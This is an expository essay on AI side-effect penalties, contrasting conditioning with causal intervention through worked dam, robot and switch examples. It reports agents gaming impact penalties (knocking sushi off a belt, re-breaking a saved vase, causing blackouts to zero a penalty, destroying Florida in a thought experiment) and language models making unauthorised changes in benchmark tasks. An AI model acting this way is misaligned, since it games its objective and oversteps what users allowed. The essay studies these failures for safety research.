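# Conditioning versus causal intervention in measures of an AI agent's side effects

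## What does a measure of side effects compare?

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI agent causes but that its task did not call for. An impact measure quantifies how far the agent changes the world relative to some baseline, and designers usually subtract the result from the agent's reward as a penalty. Most impact measures compare the world in which the agent acts with an imagined world in which it does nothing. A designer can work out what that imagined world would be like by conditioning, which means asking what to expect given that the agent did nothing, or by intervention, which means asking what would follow if someone made the agent do nothing. The two methods can give different answers, and sometimes the difference is large enough to make a harmful action look protective.

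The standard example of a side effect is a broken vase. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can anticipate every such side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which describes a test environment for side effects, points out that it is trivial to teach an agent to avoid the particular side effects it is tested on, so a good score on those is weak evidence about whether it avoids others.

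Software agents have side effects too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, on which eleven language models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer's email might also comment on a linked internal ticket. Ambiguous requests account for more than half of the violations, because on those tasks the benchmark counts any change made before a clarifying question as a violation. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorised change. The researchers could count these cases because they had listed the changes the user permitted in each task. Such a list is feasible for a mail client, where every change goes through a tool call that leaves a record, but nobody could write one for a kitchen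 or a power grid.

Designers who cannot list every unwanted side effect often penalise change in general instead. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why this might work. They split the reward into a part about the task and a part about how the agent should treat its surroundings. The second part is much easier to get wrong because it has to cover everything that could happen outside the task. But people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves, so penalising change roughly captures the preferences that nobody wrote down. The match is imperfect because some changes are neutral or welcome. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) objects that such penalties ignore human preferences and may punish all side effects equally.

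### The penalty and its two parts

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the general form:

U = u − μR

Here u is the utility the AI gets from its task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets how much impact matters relative to the task. u is meant to have an upper bound and R to have none, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh an arbitrarily large impact.

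For an agent that acts step by step, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the same idea as a reward at each time step t:

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

The agent is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ and earns the task reward r. The next state is sₜ₊₁, the baseline state for that moment is s′ₜ₊₁, and d measures how far apart the two are. The weight, now β, must be set so that the penalty deters side effects the task doesn't require without deterring those it does. The paper's example is making an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but an omelette requires broken eggs, while the robot can avoid the vase by taking slightly longer. With a suitable β, the penalty is larger than the gain from saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, but smaller than the reward for making the omelette. A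 ban on all irreversible changes would rule out making the omelette as well as breaking the vase.

That leaves the designer with two further choices, the baseline s′ and the measure of deviation d. Choosing d is harder than it looks. Any action rearranges particles, and the differences spread, so d has to ignore nearly all of them and register the ones people care about. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an argument that a natural choice of d can fail badly. In their example, an AI's actions push the Earth very slightly off balance, and the AI can calculate that this will shift the planets' orbits in a billion years. If d measures how much mass has moved, killing every human being counts as a tiny effect by comparison. Even in simpler cases, the result depends on how the environment is described. Amodei and colleagues point out that an environment with a spinning fan may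 count as constant or as constantly changing.

The simplest baseline is the initial state, the state of the world when the agent started, so that s′ₜ = s₀ at every step. This works when nothing changes except through the agent. Otherwise, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) observes, it penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, even the movement of a clock's hands. The agent can then raise its reward by preventing those changes. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this in a small grid world where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry restaurant customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it touches the sushi. With a penalty based on the initial state, the trained agent knocked the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would have been an irreversible change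 from that state.

The inaction baseline deals with this because it is the state the world would have reached by time t if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the eating adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues assume the agent has a no-op, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. They construct the baseline by having the agent take the no-op at every step from the start.

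Comparing the agent's actions with doing nothing also has problems. In another of their grid worlds, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so every further moment it stays whole counts as deviation. To limit that deviation, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A later variant, the stepwise baseline, avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that same moment. Inaction can also be unsafe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the side-effects literature uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour, not as a standard of good performance.

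Researchers also disagree about what "had the agent never acted" means. Armstrong and Levinstein take it to mean the world given that nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. Krakovna and colleagues take it to mean a world where the agent is present but performs no-ops. Lindner and colleagues remark that these worlds are slightly different, since an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. The two definitions also differ in their logic, because the first conditions on the event that nobody switched the AI on.

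### Finding the inactive days, or making them

Suppose an office logs each day whether the corridor was crowded, whether the cleaning robot ran, and whether the vase in the corridor broke. The robot's controller tends to park it when the corridor is crowded. People in a crowd sometimes knock the vase over, and so does the robot when it runs.

The office manager wants to know how the vase would fare without the robot. Conditioning means picking out the days in the log when the robot stood still and counting the breakages. Intervening means taking out the robot's battery on days chosen without regard to the crowd, and counting the breakages on those days. Conditioning selects mostly crowded days, because crowding is the usual reason the robot stands still, and vases break more often on crowded days whatever the robot does. Intervening gives an ordinary mix of crowded and quiet days.

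In notation, let A be the robot's action, C the crowding, and Y the outcome, with Y = 1 if the vase breaks and 0 if it survives. The conditional probability of an outcome y given an action a is

P(Y=y | A=a) = P(Y=y, A=a) / P(A=a)

that is, the share of the cases with action a in which the outcome was y. It has no value if action a never occurs. The conditional expectation E[Y | A=no-op] is the average of Y over the cases in which the robot stood still. For the manager's second method there is a separate symbol, the do-operator, which comes from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl: E[Y | do(A=no-op)] is the average of Y when something outside the system sets A to no-op.

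A causal graph shows the difference. It has a dot for each of C, A and Y, and an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. In the office, an arrow runs from C to A because the controller responds to the crowd, from C to Y because people bump into the vase, and from A to Y because the robot does too. Crowding is therefore a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that an intervention on a variable is represented by deleting every arrow that points into it. Taking out the battery deletes the arrow from C to A and leaves the other two, while reading the log leaves all three in place.

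The graph shows what affects what, but not how. For that one needs a structural causal model, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define by four ingredients: background variables U that come from outside the model, a probability distribution over them, the variables V that the model explains, and for each variable in V a function that fixes its value. For the office the functions are

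C ← f₁(U₁)
A ← f₂(C, U₂)
Y ← f₃(A, C, U₃)

where the left-pointing arrow means "takes its value from". All the chance is in the U's: the weather that fills the corridor, a glitch in the controller, a stray elbow. Once they have their values, the functions settle everything else about the day.

Conditioning on the no-op means running the model's three functions unchanged for every possible setting of the U's, discarding the settings in which A did not come out as no-op, and averaging Y over the rest, weighted by their probabilities. This changes the mixture of days under consideration but not the robot's controller. Intervening means replacing the second line with A ← no-op, which overrides the controller, and running the functions again for every setting. Y is then averaged over all the settings with their original probabilities, so the mixture of days stays the same.

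If the designer cares only about the vase, the impact of running the robot is a difference between two averages, and there are two candidates for it:

E[Y | A=run] − E[Y | A=no-op]

E[Y | do(A=run)] − E[Y | do(A=no-op)]

The measures in the literature use more elaborate outcomes than one vase, but each of them has to get its second term from somewhere.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels. Conditioning belongs to the first, association, which covers what one observation indicates about another, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Intervening belongs to the second, which covers the effects of acting, such as whether taking an aspirin will stop my headache. The third level, counterfactuals, concerns a case that has already happened,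 such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. Information from one level does not in general answer questions from a level above. For instance, sales records are not enough to determine what would happen if a shop doubled its price, because the market may have been different when the price was high before. For an agent on the road, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, contrast the interventional question of whether braking hard will avoid an accident with the counterfactual question of whether the hard braking prevented one. According to *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), interventional questions typically concern the future and counterfactual ones the past.

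After the robot has run in the office and the vase has broken, the counterfactual question is whether the vase would have survived that same day if the robot had stood still. To answer it, we keep only the settings of the U's that fit what happened, replace the second line with A ← no-op, and run the functions again with those settings, so that the crowd and the elbows are the same as they were that day. The answer is the probability P(Y=0 under A=no-op | A=run, Y=1), where the part before the bar describes the hypothetical world and the part after it describes the actual one. No experiment can sample this probability directly, because we cannot repeat the same day with the robot standing still.

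Writers on side effects use all three levels, often without saying when they switch. Armstrong and Levinstein use conditional probability for simplicity, but add in a footnote that a causal or counterfactual supposition might be preferable for someone interested in the AI's consequences. Krakovna and colleagues call their inaction baseline a counterfactual state and obtain it from a policy of no-ops. Naiff and Goel speak of counterfactual reasoning when the event is in the past and causal reasoning when it is in the future. *SafeLife 1.0* acknowledges that a full account of an agent's effects would need a theory of causality, but uses a heuristic instead. The choice can determine what an agent is penalized for. In the office example, a penalty based on conditioning would attribute the calm of the quiet days on which the robot runs to the robot. We therefore need to ask which of these quantities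 a given measure computes, and whether that affects what the agent ends up doing.

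## When do conditioning and intervening give different answers?

Conditioning and intervening give different answers when the cases in which the agent acts already differ, in ways that affect the outcome, from those in which it doesn't. In the office example, that difference was the crowd. A dam is a better example for working out how large the error can get.

An automatic controller opens or closes a dam gate each day. A storm occurs on one day in five and affects both the controller and the chance of flood damage in the valley below. The log records the gate's position and whether there was damage, but not the weather, so the storm is a hidden confounder. Let A be the gate's position, and let Y be 1 if there was damage that day and 0 otherwise.

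### A harmless gate and a harmful one

Suppose first that the gate is harmless. The floods come from streams that join the river below the dam, so damage has probability 0.5 in a storm and 0 in fair weather, whether or not the gate is open. The controller opens the gate with probability 0.9 in a storm and 0.1 in fair weather.

Take 1,000 days with exactly these frequencies. There are 200 stormy days, and the controller opens the gate on 180 of them. It also opens the gate on 80 of the 800 fair days. That makes 260 days with the gate open, and 90 of them bring damage (half of the 180 stormy ones). The gate stays closed on the other 740 days, of which 20 are stormy and 10 bring damage. Conditioning therefore gives

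E[Y | A=open] = 90/260 ≈ 0.346

E[Y | A=closed] = 10/740 ≈ 0.014

and an apparent impact of 0.33. To intervene, an engineer bolts the gate open for 1,000 days. There are still 200 storms and half of them still bring damage, so the average is 100/1,000 = 0.1. With the gate bolted shut, the average is 0.1 again. The gate has no impact.

Now suppose that the gate is harmful: opening it adds 0.1 to the chance of damage in either weather. The controller's habits are also the other way round, so it opens the gate with probability 0.1 in a storm and 0.9 otherwise. The gate is open on 20 stormy days, 12 of which bring damage (probability 0.6), and on 720 fair days, 72 of which bring damage (probability 0.1). It is closed on 180 stormy days, 90 of which bring damage, and on 80 fair days, which bring none. Conditioning gives

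E[Y | A=open] = (12 + 72)/740 ≈ 0.114

E[Y | A=closed] = 90/260 ≈ 0.346

With the gate bolted open, damage occurs on 120 of the 200 stormy days and 80 of the 800 fair days, so the overall chance of damage is 0.2. With the gate bolted shut, the chance is 0.1. Opening the gate therefore raises the chance of damage by 0.10, but conditioning makes it look as if opening the gate lowers it by 0.23.

| | Damage, gate open | Damage, gate closed | Difference |
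|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless gate, conditioning | 0.346 | 0.014 | +0.33 |
| Harmless gate, intervening | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Harmful gate, conditioning | 0.114 | 0.346 | −0.23 |
| Harmful gate, intervening | 0.200 | 0.100 | +0.10 |

A penalty on expected damage, if computed by conditioning, would reward the agent for opening the harmful gate. A penalty on the absolute size of the change would count against the agent, but would be more than twice as large as it should be.

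In both versions a storm adds 0.5 to the chance of damage, so the error has a simple form:

apparent impact = true effect + 0.5 × [P(storm | open) − P(storm | closed)]

For the harmful gate this is 0.10 + 0.5 × (0.027 − 0.692) ≈ −0.23. The sign would be wrong for any harmful effect smaller than 0.33. The last term also depends on when the controller opens the gate. If the controller opened the harmless gate on 90% of fair days as well as 90% of stormy ones, the difference in brackets and the apparent impact would both be zero, although nothing in the valley would have changed. So an agent could lower a conditional impact score by acting more often when there is no reason to.

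A longer log wouldn't settle whether opening the gate causes damage. Suppose the weather plays no part at another dam, where the controller opens the gate at random on 26% of days. Damage follows on 34.6% of the open days and 1.4% of the closed ones. The log looks just like that of the harmless gate, but here opening the gate adds 0.33 to the chance of damage. Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects*, prove that more than one causal effect fits any log that shows only the action and the outcome, if the two may share a hidden cause and every combination of them occurs.

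### When the two agree

Pearl derives the basic condition for agreement in *Causal inference in statistics*. The outcome is Y = f(A, U), where A is the action and U is everything else that affects the outcome. As in the office model, intervening averages over all values of U, while conditioning averages only over those that occur with the given action. The two therefore agree if U is independent of A. In the dam example, U includes the storm, and the controller reacts to storms, so U and A are not independent.

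The usual way to check this on a causal graph is the back-door condition. A back-door path is a chain of arrows, pointing in either direction, that runs from the action to the outcome and begins with an arrow into the action. At the dam there is one: gate ← storm → damage. A set of variables Z is sufficient for adjustment if it meets two requirements:

- No member of Z is a descendant of the action, meaning something that the action affects directly or through other variables.
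- Z blocks every back-door path. It blocks a path if some variable on the path is in Z and has an arrow of the path leading out of it. It also blocks a path on which two arrows meet head to head at a variable, so long as neither this variable nor any of its descendants is in Z.

For such a set, with capital letters dropped for brevity, the adjustment formula is

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z)

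while the ordinary conditional probability is

P(y | a) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) P(z | a)

The two sums differ only in their weights. Intervening weights each z by its overall frequency, and conditioning weights it by its frequency among the cases with action a. The sums are equal exactly when the action is independent of Z, the outcome doesn't depend on Z once we know the action, or the differences in weight happen to cancel out.

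If the engineers at the harmful gate start to record the weather, they can use the formula. Storms have probability 0.2 and fair weather 0.8. With the gate open, damage has probability 0.6 in a storm and 0.1 in fair weather, so its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.20. With the gate closed, damage has probability 0.5 in a storm and 0 in fair weather, so its overall probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The difference, 0.10, is the true effect of opening the gate, which the engineers can calculate without bolting it.

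Without adjustment, conditioning and intervening are guaranteed to give the same answer only if every back-door path is blocked. Randomising the action achieves this, because the weather cannot influence a controller that acts on a coin flip. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) gives the general rule. Its second rule allows an intervention to be replaced with an observation whenever the other actions and observations in the expression leave no back-door path open.

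Pearl also shows that adjusting for the direct causes of an action is always enough to identify its effect, however complicated the rest of the graph is. This helps in measuring an AI agent's impact because a designer can often record all the inputs to a software controller, whereas nobody can list everything that leads a doctor to prescribe a drug.

### Fully observed decision processes

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, usually models the environment as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent sees the state sₜ and takes an action aₜ, and the next state depends only on these two and on chance:

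aₜ = π(sₜ, εₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, aₜ, ηₜ)

Here π is the agent's policy, and the noise terms εₜ and ηₜ are independent of each other and of everything earlier. Suppose the log contains the full state. Then

P(sₜ₊₁=s′ | sₜ=s, aₜ=a) = P(g(s, a, ηₜ)=s′ | sₜ=s, aₜ=a) = P(g(s, a, ηₜ)=s′)

The last expression is P(s′ | s, do(a)). We can drop the condition in the last step because ηₜ is independent of how the state or the action came about. So in any given state, conditioning on the action and intervening on it give the same prediction for the next step.

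This result applies to an agent that chooses its actions from a state its designers can also see. According to *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers generally assume there is no confounding in this setting, but it can arise when a learner passively observes someone else's behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if the logging policy depends on a hidden variable, the action carries information about that variable, and P(s′ | s, a) no longer equals P(s′ | s, do(a)). A model fitted to the log will then learn the conditional probability instead of the interventional one, and any long-run value calculated from the logged transitions can also be wrong.

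Conditioning and intervening can give different answers even when the state is recorded, if the noise in the action also affects the reward. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a shop whose manager sees the stock and decides whether to reorder. A random operating error affects both the decision and the day's profit. In the records, the probability of a profit is 0.1 whatever the stock and the decision, because the error's two influences cancel out, so the decision appears to make no difference. If we set the decision from outside in the same equations, the influences no longer cancel. For either level of stock, one decision then gives a profit with probability 0.82 and the other with probability 0.18.

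Side-effect measures often require predicting what happens after a long run of inaction, but the agreement holds only one step at a time. In the harmless gate example, suppose the log includes the weather, today is fair, and tomorrow's weather is independent of today's. Given that the gate stays closed both days, the chance of a storm tomorrow is only 0.027, because the controller would almost certainly have opened the gate in a storm. If an engineer bolts the gate shut for both days, the chance is still 0.2. Conditioning on a whole sequence of no-ops selects the histories in which the agent had no reason to act. The correct method is to predict one step under the no-op, predict the next no-op step from each state that may result, and average those predictions, weighted by the probability of each state.

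### Why overlap matters too

The adjustment formula contains P(y | a, z), which is defined only if action a sometimes occurs in situation z. If the controller opened the gate in every storm, the log would contain no storm with the gate closed. Closing it in a storm might be harmless or might burst the dam, and the log would be the same either way. Statisticians call this requirement overlap, or positivity. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) defines it as a non-zero probability of the action for every combination of confounders that occurs in the population, and distinguishes a deterministic kind from a stochastic kind. A rule against closing the gate in storms would violate deterministic positivity, and no amount of data would help. If the controller sometimes closes the gate in storms but happened not to this year, the log violates only stochastic positivity, and a longer log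 may include such cases.

Chen and Darwiche (2024) prove in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* that if the action can affect the outcome, the causal effect is not computable without a guarantee that each action has a nonzero probability of occurring. When the log includes the confounder, it is enough that every action is possible at every value of the confounder that occurs. Papers commonly make the stronger assumption that every combination of values of all the variables has positive probability, but this is often just a technical convenience.

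Bareinboim and colleagues use a clinic example to illustrate confounding, but the example also involves a lack of overlap. Doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of their patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Only younger patients recover, and treatment 0 works up to a somewhat higher age than treatment 1. In one version of the numbers, nobody on treatment 0 recovers and 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do, although giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40% and giving everyone treatment 1 would cure only 30%. Adding age to the records would remove the confounding, but the records still wouldn't show what would happen if everyone got the same treatment, because no patient in the oldest fifth received treatment 1 and no younger patient received treatment 0.

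AI agents often behave like these doctors. Many trained agents always take the action they rate highest, so the same inputs always lead to the same action. Adjusting for all of the agent's inputs then removes the confounding but also removes the overlap. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which adding variables to the adjustment may control confounding better but make overlap harder to satisfy. One option is to have the agent occasionally act at random, where that is safe. Another is to adjust for a smaller set of variables that still blocks the back-door paths.

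When a robot's actions are continuous, its no-op may be a motor torque of exactly zero, which has probability zero under a continuous distribution. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) warns that identities between conditional and interventional quantities may then hold for almost all values but fail at a particular one, which could be the no-op.

### Conditioning on a consequence of the action

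The back-door condition rules out adjusting for anything in the log that the action affects. One reason is that two independent causes become dependent when we condition on their common consequence. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. Once a witness testifies that at least one coin landed tails, learning that the first landed heads tells us that the second landed tails.

Suppose the dam's gate is harmless and the controller opens it by flipping a coin, so there is no confounding. A high-water alarm downstream goes off if the gate is open or there is a storm, and an analyst keeps only the days with an alarm. If the gate was closed on such a day, there must have been a storm, so the probability of damage is 0.5. If the gate was open, a storm has its usual probability of 0.2, so the probability of damage is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Opening the gate appears to lower the probability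 of damage by 0.4, but only because of how the days were selected. Incident reports are selected in the same way whenever both the agent and outside events can trigger a report.

Adjusting for a consequence can also hide a real effect. If the harmful gate does its damage by raising the river, comparing only days with the same river level removes the damage from the comparison. Even adjusting for events before the action can increase bias. Pearl warns against conditioning on as many earlier measurements as possible, because some of them are common consequences of still earlier causes.

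### Computing effects when the confounder is missing

A log can sometimes support a causal conclusion even when it omits the confounder. Suppose the gate affects the valley only through the water it releases, a meter records this flow, and the storm affects the flow only through the gate. The gate and the flow have no common cause, so conditioning on the gate's position gives its effect on the flow. Adjusting for the gate's position blocks the back-door path between the flow and the damage, flow ← gate ← storm → damage, and so gives the effect of the flow on damage. Combining the two effects gives the effect of the gate on damage. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this front-door adjustment and adds its own overlap condition, which here means that every flow must be possible with the gate in either position.

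Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions, covers such cases in general. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) reports that the rules are complete: if they can't remove the do-operators from an expression, then observational data can't determine the causal effect. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, confirm that the rules are complete for a single observational distribution over all the recorded variables, but show that they are not complete for arbitrary collections of partial data sets. Their counterexample has four recorded variables and three data sets, each covering only two of the variables. Together the data sets determine the joint distribution of a pair that none of them contains, yet no sequence of the rules derives it. A designer who combines logs from several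 sources therefore can't take a failed derivation as proof that the logs don't determine the effect.

Questions that mix conditioning with intervention are harder still. Suppose the harmful gate was open in a storm and damage followed. Would closing it have prevented the damage? Damage has probability 0.6 in a storm with the gate open and 0.5 with it closed, but we don't know how many storms would do damage either way. If every storm that would do damage with the gate closed would also do damage with it open, closing the gate would have prevented the damage in one case out of six. If the overlap is as small as possible, closing it would have prevented the damage in five cases out of six.

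Galhotra and Halpern, in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, get a single answer by assuming that what would happen under one setting of a variable's direct causes is independent of what would happen under another. Damage with the gate open is then no evidence about damage with the gate closed, and the answer is 0.5. The assumption gives any such question a unique answer, which one can calculate from ordinary conditional probabilities if the direct causes are observable and all their relevant settings occur. They think the assumption is reasonable for software debugging and for factories full of sensors, but accept that it fails when a hidden factor influences the outcome under several settings. It probably fails at the dam, because the strength of the storm, which isn't in the log, would affect the damage whether the gate was open or closed. So 0.5 likely overstates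 how often closing the gate would have helped.

### What to compare an intervention with

So far, the effect of opening the gate has meant the difference between opening and closing it. Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, instead compare an event's probability after an intervention with its probability when nobody intervenes. They define effects on events, such as a text being about politics, because single pixels or words are rarely sensible outcomes. In their example, a traveller has a 0.625% chance of having to pay 1,000 francs for an accident. Forcing the traveller to buy insurance lowers this to zero, and forcing the traveller to go without raises it to 1.5%, so each choice has its own effect. One of their scores is the change in probability, which they can also rescale to give more weight to changes in very rare or nearly certain events.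 Another is the largest change that any intervention in a chosen set produces.

At the harmful gate, damage occurs on 174 days in 1,000 when the controller runs as usual. Bolting the gate open raises the probability of damage by 0.026, and bolting it shut lowers it by 0.074. The difference between open and shut is the familiar 0.10, which Park and Zhou show how to recover by using the world with the gate bolted shut as the baseline. The choice of baseline matters a good deal for a side-effect penalty, and intervening correctly on the action doesn't settle it. If the controller always opened the gate, opening it would score zero against ordinary running, because that baseline would already include the harm.

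*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) recalls a distinction between active and dormant causal effects. An intervention has a dormant effect on an event if it doesn't change the event's probability by itself but does in combination with some other intervention. For example, if an agent disconnects a backup pump and the main pump never fails, the chance of a flood stays the same, so a measure that compares this action alone with the no-op will give it a score of zero. The chance of a flood rises only if somebody also switches off the main pump.

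## What if the baseline is the world given that the AI was never switched on?

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on, and they find it by conditioning on the AI being off. This looks risky because people usually switch an AI on when they have a problem for it to solve, so the days when they leave it off tend to be days without such a problem. Armstrong and Levinstein address this by having a random event determine whether the AI is switched on.

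### A switch that fails at random

The signal that turns on the AI travels along a wire through a noisy environment, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X ("not X") is the event that the gas blocks it and the AI stays off. The AI has a low impact if the future looks much the same given X as given ¬X. The designers want to use the AI, and they can make X almost certain because a conditional probability doesn't depend on how likely the condition is.

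Armstrong had tried similar devices before. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), a "master" AI can only write the code for a "disciple" AI, and a random event occasionally erases the code on the way. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), a random process with even odds decides whether the disciple receives the code at all. A commenter on the 2013 post suggested that a single AI could model the world in which a resistor takes its place, which would be an intervention. Armstrong replied that a counterfactual about the past seemed harder to specify than a future random event. Armstrong and Levinstein chose ordinary conditional probability for its simplicity, and the wire lets them use it to get the effect of an intervention.

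### Measuring the difference

A complete description of a world includes whether the AI is on, so every fully described world is impossible either given X or given ¬X. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe worlds more coarsely, by the values of millions or billions of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Variables too closely tied to the switch, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, have to stay off the list. If V is one combination of values for all the variables, the penalty is

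R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The hope is that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. But the formula as written makes R far too small, because with so many variables any single combination is extremely improbable. Suppose there are 1,000 variables, and with the AI off each is independently high or low with equal probability. An AI that fixes 900 of them and leaves the other 100 to chance has transformed the world. Yet each remaining combination has a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so R is about 10⁻³⁰. Half the sum of the differences over all combinations would be almost 1, the highest possible value. Armstrong added up the differences in a 2013 post, and Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum might work.

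Another of their measures asks how much difference X makes to things that somebody might care about. It takes a large set of utility functions u′ and a large set of facts compatible with both X and ¬X. R is the largest value of

|E[u′ | S, X] − E[u′ | S, ¬X]|

for any of the utility functions and any selection S of the facts. Because it compares averages, spreading the probability over many worlds doesn't hide a change. The facts need care, though: if the AI can influence any of them, holding them fixed brings in the bias from conditioning on a consequence.

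Armstrong and Levinstein also propose to treat an AI as low-impact if nobody could later detect that it had ever run. If no record remains of some inhabitant of nineteenth-century London, that person probably changed very little. The AI has a limited probability estimator, with expectation E′, and uses it to guess what an ideal estimator P would conclude from events g some 50 years ahead:

R = E′|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|

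b is background information from before the switch-on. An ideal observer with all the data might detect any AI, however careful, so another version of the measure gives P a growing random share of the data. R is the share at which the data become ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. The share is larger when the AI is harder to detect, so a designer would have to reverse it before using it as a penalty, for instance by subtracting it from 1.

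The standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, fails here. For distributions P and Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w)/Q(w)]

If P covers the worlds given ¬X and Q the worlds given X, then Q(w) is zero for every world that P allows, and the sum is infinite, even for an AI that does nothing. It therefore cannot rank the AI's options. Intervening on the switch wouldn't help, because no world has the signal both forced through and blocked. Coarser descriptions of the worlds do help, but the divergence is still infinite if the AI rules out any combination that could occur without it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that certain bounded divergences might work, but they don't develop the idea. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *low impact* (2016), recalls a related proposal with a denominator that could come very close to zero. An agent with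 that penalty would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties.

All these measures compare two probability distributions, rather than comparing what happened with what would have happened without the AI. The difference matters when small actions have large, unpredictable effects. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and Alice beats Bob partly because the voter had apricots instead of biscuits. Comparing that day with how it would have gone without the AI would show a large impact. But nobody could have predicted how the breakfast would affect the vote, so each result is about as likely with the AI as without it, and the measured impact is low.

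Yudkowsky objected to the 2012 version with a story in which an AI answers a question, the answer makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this and destroys Florida itself, to keep the world on its course. Someone replied in the same thread that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs, and a sneeze hardly changes the probability it assigns to a hurricane. This holds if the AI can't foresee the hurricane, but in Yudkowsky's story it can. He also worries that an AI judged only on foreseeable effects might release a poison because it doesn't know who will be hurt. The penalty would register the poison if its variables included the total number of deaths, which would change noticeably, but it might barely do so if they covered only each named person's chance of dying.

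### Does a blocked signal tell the AI anything else?

If the noise in the gas affects the outcomes only through the wire and shares no causes with them, there is no back-door path, and conditioning on ¬X gives the same answer as cutting the wire. An unstable gas in a sealed tube may come close to meeting these conditions, but rare events are easily contaminated by other causes.

Suppose the gas blocks one signal in 1,000. Independently, the power grid fails on one day in 1,000, and a grid failure also blocks the signal. Then about half the times the AI stays off, there is a blackout. Conditioning on ¬X gives a baseline with a 0.5 probability of a blackout, whereas cutting the wire by hand leaves that probability at 0.001. If blackouts were the only variable, an AI that started up and did nothing would get a penalty of 0.5 because there was no blackout. It could reduce the penalty to zero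 by causing a blackout half the time.

A gas that blocked the signal less often would make the problem worse. If it blocked only one signal in a million, 99.9% of the failures to start would be caused by blackouts. With the even odds of Armstrong's 2013 post, the baseline probability of a blackout would be only 0.002, but the AI would fail to start half the time. Making X almost certain, which conditional probability seemed to allow without any drawback, therefore makes the measure much more sensitive to any shared cause.

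Because the probabilities are the AI's own, its uncertainty about how the gas behaves can have the same effect as a physical shared cause. Suppose it is 99% confident in a theory on which the gas blocks one signal in a million, and gives 1% to a theory on which it blocks one in 1,000. Given ¬X, the second theory's probability rises to 91%. If the two theories also disagree about whether a chemical plant is safe, conditioning on ¬X will change how dangerous the plant is in the AI's baseline. Cutting the wire from outside would give the AI no evidence about the gas, so its opinion of the plant would stay the same.

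Naiff and Goel restate several of these measures for an agent that acts step by step, with an action a in place of X and the no-op in place of ¬X. The formulas look the same, but they lose their protection because no gas decides whether the agent acts. The agent chooses based on what it observes, so conditioning on the no-op may select situations in which nothing needed doing, or even be evidence of a fault.

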